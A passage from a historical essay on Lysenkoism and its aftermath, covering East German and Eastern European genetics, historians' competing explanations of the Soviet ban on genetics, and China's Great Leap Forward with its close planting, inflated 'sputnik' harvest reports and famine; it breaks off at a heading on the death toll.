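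A negative result can only set an upper limit on how often something happens. If grafting changed one seedling in a hundred, an experimenter who grew 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one change. If it changed one in ten thousand, 300 seedlings would almost certainly show no change. But a breeder would have little use for such a rare effect, and Lysenko had offered grafting as a practical method.

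Genes occasionally move between grafted plants. The Scientist's *Grafts guide gene exchange* describes work by Ralph Bock and Sandra Stegemann, who doubted the rule that genetic material never mixes where two plants join. They found exchange between cells at the join. Seeds form in flowers further up, so this exchange does not support the claim that grafted plants routinely bear hybrid seed.

Stubbe published his tomato results at length, and *Trials to overcome the incompatibility of crosses* (Szteyn, 1959) cited them in a Western journal. Böhme says that later writers credited the Gatersleben experiments with substantially helping Soviet genetics to recover in the 1960s. Böhme took part in the experiments and admired Stubbe, so he may overrate their importance. Soviet geneticists already had plenty of evidence against Lysenko, so a refutation from a socialist country would have been useful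 to them mainly because opponents could not easily call it American propaganda.

Stubbe could publish safely partly because East Germany was short of scientists. Laitko (2009), in *Strategen, Organisatoren, Kritiker, Dissidenten* ("Strategists, organisers, critics, dissidents"), writes that the leadership largely spared experienced natural scientists ideological pressure and gave them material privileges to keep them in the country. Until the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, a scientist who disliked his treatment could leave for West Germany fairly easily. Party officials also knew too little natural science to direct it in detail. Stubbe never joined the party, but he took his requests straight to its leaders, including Walter Ulbricht.

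Lysenko had supporters in East Germany. Georg Schneider, a professor at Jena, promoted Lysenko's doctrine, and in the summer of 1955 he joined an official delegation that travelled to the Soviet Union to see Michurin's workplace and talk with Lysenko. Meanwhile, Stubbe taught genetics at Halle.

### Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Romania

Governments throughout Eastern Europe endorsed Michurinist biology after 1948, but some enforced it more strictly than others, and they dropped it at different times. *Human genetics in troubled times and places* is therefore too sweeping when it describes the near-destruction of Soviet genetics as extending to Eastern Europe.

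In Poland the authorities promoted Lysenkoism from 1949, but most botanists never accepted it. The geneticist Wacław Gajewski refused to support it and had to stop teaching, but he continued his research in Warsaw. Support for the doctrine collapsed when the country's leadership changed in October 1956.

Hungarian critics began to attack Lysenkoism openly in 1953, after Stalin died and Imre Nagy, a reformer, became prime minister. That year Hungary also registered a hybrid maize that the breeder Endre Pap had produced by crossing inbred lines, the method Lysenko had complained about in 1939.

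Czechoslovakia had a special difficulty because Mendel had done his experiments in Brno. The authorities moved his statue out of a public square there in 1950. But Czech researchers who took Lysenko seriously made one important discovery. Milan Hašek joined the blood vessels of chick embryos inside their eggs, hoping to show in animals the kind of mixing that Lysenko claimed for grafted plants. The grown birds did not make antibodies against each other's blood. Hašek published the result in 1953 as support for Michurinist biology. In London, Peter Medawar's group had found a similar effect in mice and correctly explained that the immune system develops tolerance to cells it is exposed to before or around birth. Hašek later accepted this explanation. Czechoslovak genetics recovered gradually, and in August 1965 Brno hosted an international meeting in Mendel's honour.

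Romania kept the doctrine until the mid-1960s. The same leaders were still in power in the early 1960s, and Gheorghe Gheorghiu-Dej, who had led the party since the 1940s, remained in charge until his death in 1965. Obedience to Moscow does not explain well why the doctrine lasted, because Soviet geneticists had an institute in Novosibirsk from 1957, and Romania's leaders were asserting their independence from the Soviet Union by the early 1960s.

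In Hungary, Poland, Romania and the Soviet Union, the doctrine lost official support around the time a senior leader left or a new one arrived. New leaders probably found it easier to drop the doctrine because they had not ordered it. In Czechoslovakia, however, the government let it fade under Antonín Novotný, who led the party from 1953 until 1968.

### Four possible explanations

Four factors could explain these differences: how quickly errors show up in practice, how far the leaders had committed themselves to one answer, whether scientists had a base that their accusers could not take away, and how much contact they had with foreign colleagues. The table's entries are rough judgements, and several are disputable.

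| Case | Quick practical test | Leaders committed to one answer | Protected base | Foreign contact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet genetics, 1948 | No | Yes | Very little | Some, held against them | Banned |
| Soviet physics, 1949 | Yes, for the bomb | No | Yes | Little | Survived |
| Soviet linguistics, 1950 | No | Only until Stalin changed course | In Georgia | Little | False doctrine dropped |
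| Soviet physiology, 1950 | No | Yes | Large, but the party could remove it | Little | New monopoly |
| East German genetics, 1950s | No | Weakly | Yes | Yes | Continued |

The speed of practical testing seems to explain the contrast between physics and farming, but it does not explain why Stalin dropped Marr's theory or why the Soviet and East German governments treated geneticists differently. Officials who ordered a bomb would see at once if it failed, whereas a bad seed treatment could go unnoticed for years because harvests varied and people were afraid to report poor results. Marr's theory had no comparable test, and wheat took as long to grow in East Germany as in the Soviet Union.

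The leaders' prior commitment to an answer fits more of the cases. Stalin badly needed both grain and a bomb. In farming he had already backed Lysenko and his theory, which, as Borinskaya and colleagues point out, also suited his plans to transform nature. In physics he had no rival theory of the nucleus to defend. The weakness of this explanation is that historians mostly infer Stalin's commitments from his decisions. Marr's doctrine had official backing for about twenty years, and an observer in 1949 would have said that the party was firmly committed to it, but Stalin rejected it in 1950.

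Independent bases of support also mattered. They protected these scientists from particular opponents, though none of the scientists was independent of the state. Kurchatov worked for Beria, Chikobava had the support of Georgia's party leaders, and Stubbe had access to Ulbricht. Orbeli ran more institutes than Chikobava did, but the party had put him in charge of them and could remove him. The USSR Academy of Sciences had more secure protection in its ballot, which it used to reject Nuzhdin in 1964. When the Central Committee removed Khrushchev that October, its list of his mistakes included his tactless manner towards the Academy.

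Foreign contact did the least to protect scientists. In 1945 Soviet geneticists had far more contact with foreign colleagues than the physicists working in secret laboratories did, and in 1947 the press used those contacts against the geneticists. Linguists returned to the international approach without foreign help. Foreign contact did give some scientists, such as Hašek, better ideas, but they could use them openly only if their governments allowed it.

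There are too few cases to rank the explanations confidently. Four factors that can each be present or absent make 16 combinations, but the table has only five cases, four of which depended on Stalin. Soviet physics differed from Soviet genetics in at least three respects, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Comparing Soviet and East German genetics is more useful because both involved the same science and many of the same crops. That rules out the speed of practical tests as the explanation for their different outcomes, but not the other three factors. Ulbricht's government had never staked much on Lysenko, which may be why Stubbe had a protected base.

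## Historians' explanations: from above or from below

Stalin's commitment to Lysenko accounts for much of what happened to Soviet genetics, but historians disagree about what produced that commitment. Some explain the affair from above, as the work of a dictatorship that chose a theory and forced scientists to accept it. Others explain it from below, arguing that scientists and middle-ranking officials brought their quarrels to the party and asked it to choose a side.

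### Dictatorship and the party's claim to rule science

Writers abroad, including Julian Huxley and Conrad Zirkle, published books on the affair as early as 1949. Two of the best-known explanations from above came later, from Soviet dissidents. Zhores Medvedev, in a history that circulated in typescript in the 1960s, put much of the blame on Stalin's personal rule. The biologist Valery Soyfer thought this understated the party's responsibility. According to Kojevnikov's 1995 review of Soyfer's *Lysenko and the Tragedy of Soviet Science*, Soyfer saw Lysenkoism as the logical outcome of party dictates in science and of the belief that workers and peasants should control the intelligentsia.

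Medvedev's account implies that a different leader might have spared genetics, whereas Soyfer's implies that almost any leader of the same party would have done similar damage. Khrushchev denounced the cult of Stalin in 1956 but went on protecting Lysenko until 1964, which supports Soyfer's view. But Soyfer's account also has a weakness, because in linguistics the party's dictates restored the sounder theory.

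The American historian David Joravsky, in *The Lysenko Affair* (1970), blamed Lysenkoism on political bosses who overruled specialists in the name of practical results. Other historians admire the book but disagree about whether it takes a Cold War view. Roll-Hansen, in an *H-Diplo Article Review* (2013), calls it both outstanding and the classic example of that view. Kojevnikov credits Joravsky as one of the first to abandon the Cold War mentality.

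Explanations from above are still current. Ptushenko (2021), in *The pushback against state interference in science*, argues that the Soviet government distrusted intellectually independent science and therefore supported a fraud. Distrust helps explain why officials ignored the geneticists' warnings, but not why the same government had funded Vavilov's institutes so generously in the 1920s.

Historians disagree partly because they used different sources. Soyfer wrote in the mid-1980s, when censors still kept Lysenko's name out of print, and he relied mostly on the Soviet press and on witnesses who were still alive. Newspapers presented party decisions as finished orders and left out scientists' requests for them. Historians who entered the party archives in the 1990s found letters containing such requests. According to Kojevnikov, in *Games of Stalinist Democracy*, the propaganda department's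 files are full of denunciations and complaints that scholars wrote about their colleagues, far more than officials could seriously consider. Archives of petitions are also biased, because they leave out the scientists who never wrote one.

### Whether Marxism required Lysenko's biology

Loren Graham, who wrote *Science and Philosophy in the Soviet Union* (1972), and Joravsky both hold the Soviet state responsible for the affair, but they deny that its philosophy required Lysenko's biology. They therefore reject a popular version of the explanation from above, which holds that communists had to reject the gene because their aim of remaking human beings needed a theory in which better conditions improve heredity.

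Marx and Engels left no doctrine of heredity for the Soviet state to enforce. Joravsky points out that they wrote about biology only occasionally, in letters and notebooks. Engels's *Anti-Dühring*, the only long comment on natural science that either man published, shows a layman's lack of interest in the technical problems.

Soviet Marxists also kept changing their minds about biology, and Kojevnikov lists their main verdicts in *Toward a Post-Cold War Historiography*. Around 1930 they judged Lamarckism ideologically wrong, which in practice favoured genetics. By 1948 they had chosen a version of Lamarckism, and after 1964 they accepted molecular biology as the correct science of life. Marxism cannot have required any one of these positions, since its official interpreters could reconcile it with all of them.

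The argument about remaking human beings also applies to harmful conditions. If children inherit the effects of what their parents live through, then centuries of serfdom should have damaged the heredity of Russian peasants, which would have been an awkward conclusion for a government of workers and peasants.

Stalin himself is the best evidence on the other side, because he did connect Marxism with neo-Lamarckism, and his view was the one that mattered in 1948. Young notes that in 1906 Stalin wrote that neo-Lamarckism was replacing neo-Darwinism, and took this as proof of a law of dialectics. This shows that his preference was old and that he could justify it in Marxist terms, but not that he got it from Marxism. Other party members who had read the same books defended genetics.

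The Marxist biologists Levins and Lewontin went further than Joravsky and Graham. In the essay that Young discusses, they wrote that nothing in Marx, Lenin or Mao can contradict particular physical facts. They saw dialectical materialism as a set of warnings, for example that conditions change and that studying a thing in isolation may hide its interactions. They thought Lysenko's supporters were wrong to use it to settle physical questions. This view clears Marxism of the charge, but a philosophy that can never conflict with a fact offers little help in choosing between two theories. Young, a Marxist himself, thought their position too modest.

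### Scientists and officials who needed each other

In *Stalinist Science*, Krementsov describes a symbiosis between bureaucrats and scientists. He rejects the picture of two solid blocs, with bureaucrats as oppressors and scientists as defenders of intellectual freedom. The symbiosis produced a more frightening system of control than critics of the Soviet Union had imagined, but some scientists learned to avoid that system or exploit it against their rivals.

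It can be hard to say which bloc someone belonged to. Anton Zhebrak, the wheat geneticist who sought American help in 1945, complained to the party about Lysenko in 1945 and 1946 while he was an official in the Central Committee's propaganda department. In those years he also lobbied for a second genetics institute with himself as director. In the autumn of 1946, someone apparently complained that too many of the department's staff were seeking seats in the USSR Academy of Sciences. Kojevnikov suggests that this may be why the Academy elected Dubinin that year and not Zhebrak. Many of Lysenko's active critics in the 1930s were also party members, though Lysenko was not.

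Zhebrak and Lysenko both looked for patrons, but only Lysenko wanted his patron to close down the other side's research. Zhebrak wanted a second institute, which would have left Lysenko's in place. In October 1947 Lysenko asked Stalin for administrative measures against genetics itself.

### Debates run like party meetings

Kojevnikov notes that an official party history of 1959 claimed five great ideological successes in scholarship: philosophy in 1947, biology in 1948, linguistics and physiology in 1950, and political economy in 1951. Critics abroad singled out biology because it best fitted their picture of a regime that crushed science. The five cases together follow no single doctrine, but Kojevnikov argues that they shared a set of procedures, which scholars adopted from party life.

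One procedure was the disputation, in which party members could argue openly about a theoretical question until the authorities decided it. Another was "criticism and self-criticism", in which subordinates attacked a local boss while a more senior official presided. The boss was supposed to confess rather than defend himself. The senior leadership valued such meetings because local bosses otherwise controlled what it heard. Participants who knew the rules often did not know the result in advance.

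The model for this kind of discussion was a meeting of philosophers in June 1947. They met to criticize Georgii Aleksandrov, who ran the party's propaganda department and had won a Stalin Prize for a history of Western philosophy. Word had spread that Stalin disliked the book. A first meeting in January had been too polite, so Andrei Zhdanov summoned the philosophers again, chaired the meeting himself and invited free criticism without telling them what was wrong with the book. Almost fifty people spoke in just over a week, and twenty more submitted their speeches in writing. They had to guess at Aleksandrov's mistakes, and rival groups of philosophers guessed in ways that suited themselves. Aleksandrov repented skilfully. He lost his party post that September but became director of the Institute of Philosophy, which put him in charge of his critics.

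This helps explain Lysenko's letters in the spring of 1948. Yuri Zhdanov, in his lecture that April, had portrayed Lysenko as a local boss who suppressed his subordinates, and a boss who complained about criticism from below broke the rules. So Lysenko presented his own school as a minority under attack from the biological authorities, portrayed Zhdanov as the overbearing boss, and appealed to Stalin as referee. Stalin accepted these roles, and Zhdanov had to write the letter of self-criticism.

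Kojevnikov also stresses chance. Nobody could predict which of the thousands of letters to Stalin would reach his desk and stir his feelings, but once one did, the matter became supremely important. Officials then had to present the outcome as a matter of high principle. Kojevnikov thinks historians have too often mistaken such justifications for causes.

His account fits the spring of 1948 better than the August session. The participants in August may have followed the rules of a party congress, but the organisers had secured a majority beforehand.

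The two historians who explain events from below also disagree with each other. Krementsov attributes the postwar debates to the party agencies' wish to control the scientific community and make the Central Committee the highest authority on scientific questions. Kojevnikov objects that Krementsov generalises from biology alone. The physics conference supports his objection, because the Secretariat postponed it in 1949 and so passed up an excellent chance to assert control.

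### What Joravsky and Kojevnikov disputed

Joravsky answered Kojevnikov in the same journal with *The Perpetual Province* (1998). According to Kojevnikov's reply, Joravsky welcomed the move away from tales of good and bad men. He mainly objected that Kojevnikov, in studying rituals, paid too little attention to moral differences, since some scientists had refused to play by the party's rules and had appealed to the norms of world science. His other main objection was that Kojevnikov missed a real change of policy in 1950, when Stalin's article on linguistics began a retreat towards normal scholarship.

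Kojevnikov replied that he had postponed moral judgement because an observer who does not know the rules can easily judge wrongly. One of the first Western commentators on the 1947 dispute, for example, mistook Aleksandrov, a party hack, for a brave defender of objective scholarship. Kojevnikov also denied that universal scientific norms exist, because sociologists had failed to find them operating anywhere in practice. He preferred to compare Soviet self-criticism with the rituals of other academic cultures, such as peer review and letters of recommendation.

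The comparison with peer review is useful up to a point, since peer review can also be unfair and reviewers sometimes use it against rivals. But an author rejected by one journal can try another, while a Soviet geneticist in September 1948 had nowhere else to send a paper. Joravsky is also right that some people did not take part in the game. A theory about its rules cannot explain why Rapoport refused to recant in August 1948 when Zhukovskii gave in.

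Kojevnikov disagreed with Joravsky about 1950, arguing that the linguistics debate followed the same rules as the biology debate and merely had a better result. He dates the retreat from party control to after Stalin's death. Pollock found sharp criticism of Lysenko inside the Central Committee in Stalin's last years, which gives Joravsky some support. But the 1952 commission included Lysenko and his allies, and it changed almost nothing. The party's attitude may have begun to shift in 1950, but the procedures geneticists faced did not change.

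### Wishful thinking in science policy

In *A lesson from Lysenkoism?*, Nils Roll-Hansen (2010) asks why a Soviet government that prided itself on being scientific rejected the most advanced theory in biology and printed the proceedings in several languages for foreign readers. He answers that its leaders probably believed Lysenko was right and expected scientists abroad to eventually agree. Stalin's edits to the 1948 report, which removed much of the talk of "bourgeois" science, support this reading.

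Roll-Hansen then asks why the leaders did not get better advice. He thinks Soviet Marxism did its harm through its theory of science, not through any view of heredity. Soviet Marxists questioned the distinction between facts and values and treated political practice as a guide to truth, which made it easy for both scientists and politicians to believe what they hoped was true. The state was also building up farm research too fast to maintain the usual standards for appointments.

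On this account Vavilov shares the responsibility, because he did more than anyone else to build the system. He gave Lysenko's methods a prominent place in *Theoretical Foundations of Plant Breeding*, the treatise he edited in 1935, and was still vigorously defending Lysenko in scientific debates that summer.

A reader commenting under Roll-Hansen's article objected that it made no allowance for terror. This is a little unfair, since he does say that the suppression of public criticism made mistakes hard to correct, and he adds in his 2013 review that the terror of 1936–1937 ended Vavilov's hope of convincing the leaders by experiment. But the commenter had found a weakness. Roll-Hansen writes that by 1948 the demand for quick practical success had seriously eroded independent scientific judgement, and the postwar evidence suggests otherwise. Borinskaya and colleagues report that in December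 1945 the USSR Academy's own leaders objected to giving Lysenko a seat on its Presidium because scientists thought poorly of him. After the war, biologists, including plant breeders, flooded the Central Committee with complaints about him. These people could judge Lysenko's work well but had no power to act on their judgement.

Roll-Hansen's thesis is therefore strongest for the years up to 1935, when many scientists wanted to believe in vernalization and few people had yet died for doubting it. Lysenko needed 35 new academicians in 1948, which shows that wishful thinking no longer dominated biology by then.

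### Grain, peasants and suspect experts

Levins and Lewontin describe Lysenkoism as a movement that grew out of material, political and ideological conditions together. They reject both the explanation that reduces it to Stalin's patronage and the view, held by some Maoists, that Lysenko's doctrine was a triumph of dialectical materialism.

The food supply was the most urgent of these conditions. Young, who builds on their essay, cites Stalin's speech to students in May 1928. Sown area and grain output had recovered to pre-war levels, but only half as much grain reached the market as before the war. Small peasant farms grew more than 80 per cent of the grain and traditionally consumed at least 85 per cent of it, which left them about 12 per cent of the national harvest to sell. The government decided to take more by force, the peasants resisted, and officials needed a way to raise yields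 on the resulting farms.

Young also sees the influence of a dispute among economic planners. One group, confusingly called "geneticists", argued that a plan had to start from the existing economy. Their opponents, the "teleologists", wanted to set the goal first and overcome the obstacles by effort. Stalin sided against the "geneticists", and Young connects this faith in willpower with the appeal of a biology that promised to remake plants. The connection is suggestive but loose, because a planner could set impossible steel targets without believing that chilling a plant's seed changes its heredity.

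Levins and Lewontin are more convincing on the suspicion of experts. Most senior scientists of 1930 came from the pre-revolutionary middle classes, and many had opposed the Bolsheviks. The state kept them on because it had nobody to replace them. Soyfer treats the wish to control the intelligentsia as a party dogma, whereas Levins and Lewontin say that the suspicion arose partly from what these scientists had done. Both may be right about 1930, but the suspicion fell on the wrong people. By Levins and Lewontin's own account, Vavilov had been enthusiastic about the revolution from its early days.

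### Stalin as leader and as recruit

Historians ask whether Stalin led the campaign or others recruited him. He was hardly involved at the start. Lukas Joos has traced how Ukrainian farm officials made Lysenko famous in 1929, six years before Stalin shouted "Bravo" at him. In 1948 the initiative again came from below, when Lysenko wrote to Stalin in April.

The geneticists' side also sought Stalin's support. Kojevnikov cites a letter attacking Lysenko that S. I. Alikhanov sent to Stalin on 6 May 1948, less than three weeks after Lysenko's own appeal. Since Stalin received appeals from both sides, the letters alone can't explain his decision. By his own account on 31 May, he chose Lysenko despite knowing some of his faults. The explanations from below and from above therefore each cover part of what happened, because scientists brought the question to Stalin and he decided it.

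It is harder to choose between ideology and farm policy as explanations, because both gave Stalin reason to support Lysenko. Farm policy explains the 1931 order well, since officials then wanted grain and Lysenko had not yet said much about heredity. It only partly explains the 1948 ban on genetics in universities. Stalin could have paid for trials of branching wheat, as he promised in October 1947, without banning genetics. The ban also required believing that the geneticists were wrong and that their error did harm, and Stalin's Lamarckism accounts for the first of these beliefs.

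### When the geneticists' defeat became certain

Borinskaya and colleagues write that Lysenko "was guaranteed to win". They point to Stalin's beliefs about heredity, his need for people to blame after the postwar famine, and the Cold War, which cast suspicion on people friendly to the West.

These points give good reason to expect that Stalin would not let the geneticists destroy Lysenko, but less reason to expect a ban on genetics. The two schools had existed side by side since the debate of 1939, on terms that favoured Lysenko, and Yuri Zhdanov proposed in his lecture that this continue on fairer terms. In the winter after Stalin's letter to Lysenko, party officials allowed criticism of Lysenko at three conferences, which they would have been very unlikely to do if they had known that genetics was about to be banned.

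Zhdanov also made an avoidable mistake by speaking without first getting Stalin's approval. He got Stalin's consent before the physiologists' session of 1950, and he had his way. He might have failed in 1948 however carefully he prepared, since Stalin had already written that the future belonged to Michurin. But if he had asked privately and been refused, Lysenko would have had no public insult to complain about, and the old arrangement might have lasted a few more years.

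Lysenko's survival was therefore very likely by the end of 1947. The ban became likely only after Stalin's outburst of 31 May 1948, and almost certain on 15 July, when the Politburo approved the report and the new academicians. The debate that opened on 31 July could not have changed the result.

### Whom to restrain

If rulers caused the affair, the remedy is to restrain them. Politicians may decide how much to spend on wheat research, but they should have no power to declare what wheat inherits or to dismiss people who disagree. The newer research doesn't weaken this advice, because a scientist who denounces a rival does limited damage if no official can close the rival's laboratory.

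Krementsov's and Kojevnikov's work suggests that there should also be a restraint on scientists. Lysenko got the ban on genetics by asking for it, and many less prominent figures in other fields asked for something similar. Where such requests often succeed, researchers learn to describe their rivals' mistakes as disloyalty, and politicians are asked to take sides in scientific disputes on which they had no opinion. A scientific community can discourage this by treating an appeal to a minister over a disputed fact as misconduct, whoever makes it.

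In the Soviet Union, though, a rule that scientists must keep politicians out of their disputes would have hurt the geneticists first. When they wrote to Andrei Zhdanov in 1939, Lysenko was already president of the Lenin Academy, and they had nobody outside the party to complain to. Such a rule is fair only if some other body can order a test of the disputed claim and publish the result.

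## False harvest reports and close planting in China's Great Leap Forward

In 1958, Mao Zedong's government told farmers to plant their crops several times more densely than usual. The advice came partly from Lysenko, and nobody in China could order such a test of it. Within a year, the country was entering the deadliest famine on record. Local officials had invented harvest reports, and the government was collecting grain based on them. Those reports probably did more harm than Lysenko's biology, although writers have often blamed him for the famine.

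### Michurinist biology in China, 1948–1956

Michurinist biology reached China in 1948, a year before the Communists won the civil war. *Michurinist Biology in the People's Republic of China, 1948-1956* (Schneider 2012) describes how Soviet propaganda agencies exported it and the Chinese agriculture ministry spread it through translations and lectures by Soviet guests. Luo Tianyu, a veteran party official, ran the ministry's campaign. He also headed the agricultural university in Beijing, where the geneticist C. C. Li taught until fleeing the country in 1950.

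In June 1952 the party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, attacked Luo for political errors. This did not help geneticists, because that same year the state gave his doctrine a monopoly, which lasted four years. In August 1956 geneticists and Michurinists met at a symposium in Qingdao. Long (1993), in *The influence of Lysenkoism on China's genetics*, says that Mao prompted the meeting, and that government policy had until then kept the mostly Western-trained geneticists from sharing what they knew. According to C. C. Li's recollections in the Maize Genetics Cooperation Newsletter (2012), the plan was to "just talk about genetics", and several prominent geneticists and the Lysenkoists' leader were absent.

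After the Qingdao symposium the two schools had equal standing, eight years before Lysenko lost the support of the Soviet state. But Mao had ended the Michurinist monopoly by a political decision, just as the party had created it. The Michurinists continued their work, and in 1959 one of them, Liang Zhenglan, published a survey of their achievements over the previous ten years.

The symposium also dealt with theories of heredity and gave scientists no say over what the agriculture ministry told farms to do. In 1957 Mao's Anti-Rightist Campaign punished hundreds of thousands of people who had accepted his invitation to criticise the party. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, note that the campaign sent many able officials away for re-education and left the government short of statisticians. So even though classical genetics was legal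 again, an agronomist who doubted the farm methods of 1958 had good reason to keep quiet.

### Close planting and deep ploughing

Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958, hoping to overtake British industry within fifteen years. Officials merged collective farms into much larger people's communes. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, a 2016 preliminary draft by Fan, Xiong and Zhou, reports that about 41 million people, a fifth of the farm workforce, left farming between 1957 and 1958. Most went to make iron and steel or moved to the cities.

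The communes had to grow more food with fewer workers, using the methods in Mao's eight-point charter for agriculture. Most of these, such as irrigation, manure and better seed, were ordinary good practice. Close planting and deep ploughing were also sound when used in moderation.

A farmer can often raise the yield by sowing more densely, because less sunlight falls on bare soil. Beyond a certain density, however, the plants compete for light, water and nutrients, and each bears less grain. Lysenko had claimed since 1947 that members of one species do not compete, which was why he planted acorns in clusters. In *Hungry Ghosts*, Jasper Becker traces Chinese close planting to this doctrine and reports that Mao thought plants of one kind grew more easily together.

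The expected gain from close planting depended heavily on whether plants compete. Suppose a wheat plant with no neighbours bears 3 grams of grain, and a plant growing among *d* plants per square metre bears 3/(1 + *d*/100) grams. At 200 plants per square metre, each bears 1 gram, for a yield of 200 grams. At 800, each bears a third of a gram, for a yield of about 267 grams. The extra 600 seeds weigh 24 grams, at 40 milligrams each, so quadrupling the sowing produces a net gain of only 43 grams per square metre. A follower of Lysenko would expect each plant to still bear 1 gram and would forecast a yield of 800 grams.

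The formula makes close planting look better than it is because it assumes that yield never falls as planting gets denser. In a real field, crowded stalks grow thin and topple over, and rot spreads in the damp, still air between them. Becker writes that rice growers in the south normally planted about 1.5 million seedlings per hectare. In 1958 officials told them to plant 6 to 7.5 million, and in 1959, 12 to 15 million.

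China's deep ploughing campaign grew mainly from a local example, Changge county in Henan province, whose deep digging Mao praised in May 1958. In August the Central Committee ordered deep ploughing for the whole country. The practice also had a Soviet model in Terentii Maltsev, a farmer from east of the Urals who loosened his soil deeply every few years, but it owed little to Lysenko.

Loosening packed soil lets roots grow deeper, which should also help crowded plants find water. But digging too deep buries the fertile top layer and brings up poor subsoil. Digging one hectare half a metre deep also means moving 5,000 cubic metres of earth, which would take one person 1,000 days at five cubic metres a day.

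Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, uses Chinese state archives to argue that the Leap from the outset failed to raise farm productivity, and that those in charge deliberately ignored the evidence.

### Sputnik fields

Officials called a record harvest a "sputnik", after the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Fan and colleagues list the claimed yields in jin per mu, the traditional Chinese units, and the table converts some of them.

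| Date in 1958 | Province | Crop | Claimed yield (kg per hectare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Henan | Wheat | 15,100 |
| 18 June | Hubei | Wheat | 32,600 |
| 30 June | Hebei | Wheat | 38,300 |
| 12 July | Fujian | Rice | 24,600 |
| 5 September | Guangdong | Rice | 453,300 |
| 22 September | Qinghai | Wheat | 64,400 |

The average Chinese grain yield that year was about 1,560 kilograms per hectare. The first claim in the table almost exactly matches the 15,000 kilograms per hectare that Lysenko had promised Stalin from branching wheat, and much larger claims followed within weeks. The Guangdong claim works out at 45 kilograms per square metre, enough threshed rice to cover the field to a depth of about eight centimetres.

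Many of these harvests never happened. To stage others, villagers dug up nearly ripe plants from many fields and packed them into one, where visitors could admire them and watch the grain being weighed. At an ordinary rice yield of 2,500 kilograms per hectare, matching the Guangdong claim would have taken the crop of about 180 fields of the same size. Li Zhisui, Mao's doctor, wrote in his memoirs that the party secretary of Hubei had peasants replant rice along Mao's route, so close together that the plants needed electric fans to keep them from rotting.

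Soviet farms had exaggerated the benefits of vernalization mostly by leaving out their failures. Chinese officials reported grain that nobody had grown, so they could overstate the harvest by any amount.

In June 1958 the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen argued in a youth newspaper that yields could be many times higher if plants used 30 per cent of the sunlight falling on a field. Field crops typically turn around 1 per cent of sunlight into plant matter. Qian was not an expert on wheat, but he was the country's most famous scientist, and readers who wanted to believe the "sputnik" harvest reports could cite him.

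### From commune to Beijing

Harvest figures passed from the commune to the county, the prefecture, the province and finally Beijing. Modest exaggeration at each stage can produce a large error. If a commune harvests 100 tonnes but reports 116, and the county, prefecture and province each add another 16 per cent, the figure that reaches Beijing is 181 tonnes.

Fan and colleagues explain why Beijing had few other sources of information. The state had closed the private grain markets, so a shortage could not show up as higher prices. Newspapers celebrated the sputniks. Leaders toured the provinces, but local officials arranged what they saw. The National Bureau of Statistics had no local offices, and its former director, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders but keep the true figures to themselves in case the central government ever asked for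 them.

Officials knew that caution could end a career. Pan Fusheng, the party leader of Henan, had lost his post in Mao's campaign against "rightist conservatism" because he was cautious about Mao's radical policies. Ke Qingshi, an enthusiastic supporter of Mao, joined the Politburo. Honest officials could also be put at a disadvantage if their superiors allowed for exaggeration. If Beijing assumed that every county had doubled its figures and halved them all, a county that honestly reported 100 tonnes would get credit for 50.

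In 1958 all 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues have figures over-reported their grain harvests. Shandong's report exceeded its real harvest by about 308 per cent, Sichuan's by 100 per cent and Jilin's, the least inflated, by 13 per cent. In November the vice-premier for agriculture, Tan Zhenlin, sent Mao a national estimate of 425 million tonnes. Tan had already discounted the local reports, and he guaranteed at least 375 million. The government published the lower figure and cut it to 250 million in August 1959. Statisticians later put the harvest at 200 million.

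The leaders knew officials were exaggerating but still believed the harvest was nearly twice its real size. Mao began to worry about what to do with the supposed surplus, and proposed planting grain on less land so the soil could recover. Farms sowed 128 million hectares of grain in 1958 and 116 million in 1959.

### What a false report takes from a village

The state bought grain from the communes at prices it set itself, and they could not refuse to sell. In the years before the Leap it took a little under 30 per cent of the harvest. If a village harvested 100 tonnes but its leaders reported 180, the state would take 54 tonnes at a rate of 30 per cent, leaving the village with 46. The village would have kept 70 tonnes if its leaders had reported the true harvest.

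The false harvest figure leaves the village with a third less grain, and the villagers' food supply shrinks by more than a third because seed and animal feed must come from the same grain. If seed and feed take 15 tonnes, the villagers have 31 tonnes left to eat instead of 55.

If the next harvest is 15 per cent smaller and officials honestly report 85 tonnes, the state takes 25.5 and leaves 59.5. If they still report 180, the state takes 54 and leaves 31, and after seed and feed the villagers have 16 tonnes to eat. The bad harvest alone would have reduced the village's share by 10.5 tonnes and the false report alone by 24, but together they reduce it by 39. The extra 4.5 tonnes are lost because the state takes the same amount from a smaller harvest.

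According to official figures published later, the state took about 59 million tonnes of grain in 1958, about 29 per cent of the real harvest. In 1959 it took 67 million tonnes, about 40 per cent of a harvest that had fallen to 170 million. These amounts include grain that it later sold back to the countryside. The state never collected 30 per cent of the harvest that officials claimed for the whole country, which for 1958 would have been more than 112 million tonnes, over half of the real harvest. The invented village is an extreme case compared with the national average, though the worst districts may have come close to it.

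### The Lushan meeting

By July 1959, when party leaders met at Lushan, many of them knew the harvest figures were false. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a letter criticising the Leap and the exaggerated yields. Meng and colleagues describe him as the only senior leader known to have raised the possibility of famine, but Fan and colleagues point out that his letter does not mention famine. Mao treated the letter as an attack on himself and dismissed him. A campaign against "right opportunists" followed, and by later party counts it caught more than three million officials and party members.

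Fan and colleagues argue that Peng's fate frightened local officials into reporting high harvests for another year and hiding deaths. The timing made this worse because the party had begun to moderate the Leap before the meeting, and the autumn collection of 1959, which took grain from a much smaller harvest, was only a few months away.

When a commune could not deliver the grain it had claimed, officials could conclude either that the report was false, which would incriminate the people who had passed it on, or that peasants were hiding the grain. They chose the second explanation and searched houses. The suspicion had some basis, since Meng and colleagues record that local leaders had often under-reported harvests in earlier years to keep grain back. But it led officials to treat an empty granary as evidence that grain was hidden elsewhere. The accusation of sabotage had protected vernalization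 in much the same way.

At least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960 in Xinyang, the Henan prefecture where a collective farm had reported the first wheat "sputnik". Local leaders persecuted peasants who resisted grain collection and stopped refugees from leaving to keep word from spreading. Mao learned of the disaster in October 1960.

### How many people died

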